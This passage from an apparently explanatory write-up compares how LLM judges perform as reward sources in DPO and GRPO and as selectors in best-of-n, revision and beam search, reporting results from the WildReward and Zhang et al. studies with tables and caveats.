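A judge's usefulness can also change within DPO, depending on when it labels the responses. *WildReward* tested this with 20,000 prompts and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. For both online and offline DPO, the reward model paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Online DPO, which labels new responses during training, brought clear gains, and these were larger with a *WildReward* model than with ArmoRM. Offline DPO brought almost no gains. One poor offline run is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a judge. Offline labels can still help, as in the DPO experiment that LMArena describes, where labels from the best of nine reward models raised the same starting model's Arena score by 38 points.

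### Ratings and verdicts as training rewards

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of judges in GRPO, best-of-n, revision and beam search. The tasks are open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria for a good answer. In the training experiments, the judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted results add up to the reward.

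The researchers compared true-or-false verdicts on a criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Using each of two judges, they trained two policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters separately on medicine and science, then tested each trained policy on two sets of questions. Ratings gave the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good 23% of the time, but the results differed greatly between the two judges. The last column averages the published differences, on a 100-point scale.

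| Judge | Judgment accuracy with ratings | Comparisons won by ratings | Average change in policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 | +1.1 |

When GPT-OSS-20B gave ratings instead of verdicts, it was a less accurate judge, measured by agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, but in most cases a better source of rewards. The rewards were probably better because ratings produced fewer ties. In all eight settings, fewer pairs of answers had identical rewards, and in seven, fewer groups had uniform rewards, so GRPO had more groups to learn from. A finer scale can also add noise to the rewards in those groups, but in seven of the eight settings the ratings were more consistent than the verdicts over repeated calls.

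Two other changes affected accuracy and training in roughly the same direction. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the most accurate judgments in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16. Judging all the criteria in one call saved computation but lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. It also made more groups uniform in every setting and made the smaller judge more lenient.

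Many of the differences between policies are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the three models that supplied the reference labels, and it belongs to the same family as one of the judges.

### The same judge in selection, revision and search

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B again at test time, along with a larger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In best-of-n, the chosen answers beat a single direct answer in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, and there was no sign of over-optimization in that range.

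For revision, the judge reads an answer and the rubric, picks one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight, and writes feedback without looking at the rubric again. The policy then rewrites its answer once. The judge must be able to identify a fault and explain it, which a judge that ranks answers correctly may not be able to do. Revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave better feedback in every matched comparison.

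Beam search was less dependable. The judge rated how promising each partial answer looked on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows scores for the smallest search, which kept 1 of 4 continuations at each step, and the largest, which kept 5 of 20.

| Policy and test | Direct answer | GPT-OSS-20B, smallest | GPT-OSS-20B, largest | Qwen3-30B-A3B, smallest | Qwen3-30B-A3B, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
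| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 37.6 | 46.3 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 30.7 | 44.9 | 38.1 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 40.5 | 51.0 | 45.7 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 53.0 | 66.0 |

With the Llama policy on science questions, every beam search did worse than the policy did without search, although both judges had improved answers in every best-of-n setting. In beam search, the judge has to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, and the smallest search can't recover from a bad choice because it keeps only one partial answer. Larger searches did better than smaller ones in every case.

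These gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because most real questions come without a rubric. In both revision and beam search, the judge had access to the rubric, and the final grader also scored the answers against rubrics.

The study also does not show whether the best judge for training is the best one at test time. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat GPT-OSS-20B in all 12 beam-search comparisons, but the researchers never used it to supply rewards for training. They compared ratings with verdicts only in GRPO.
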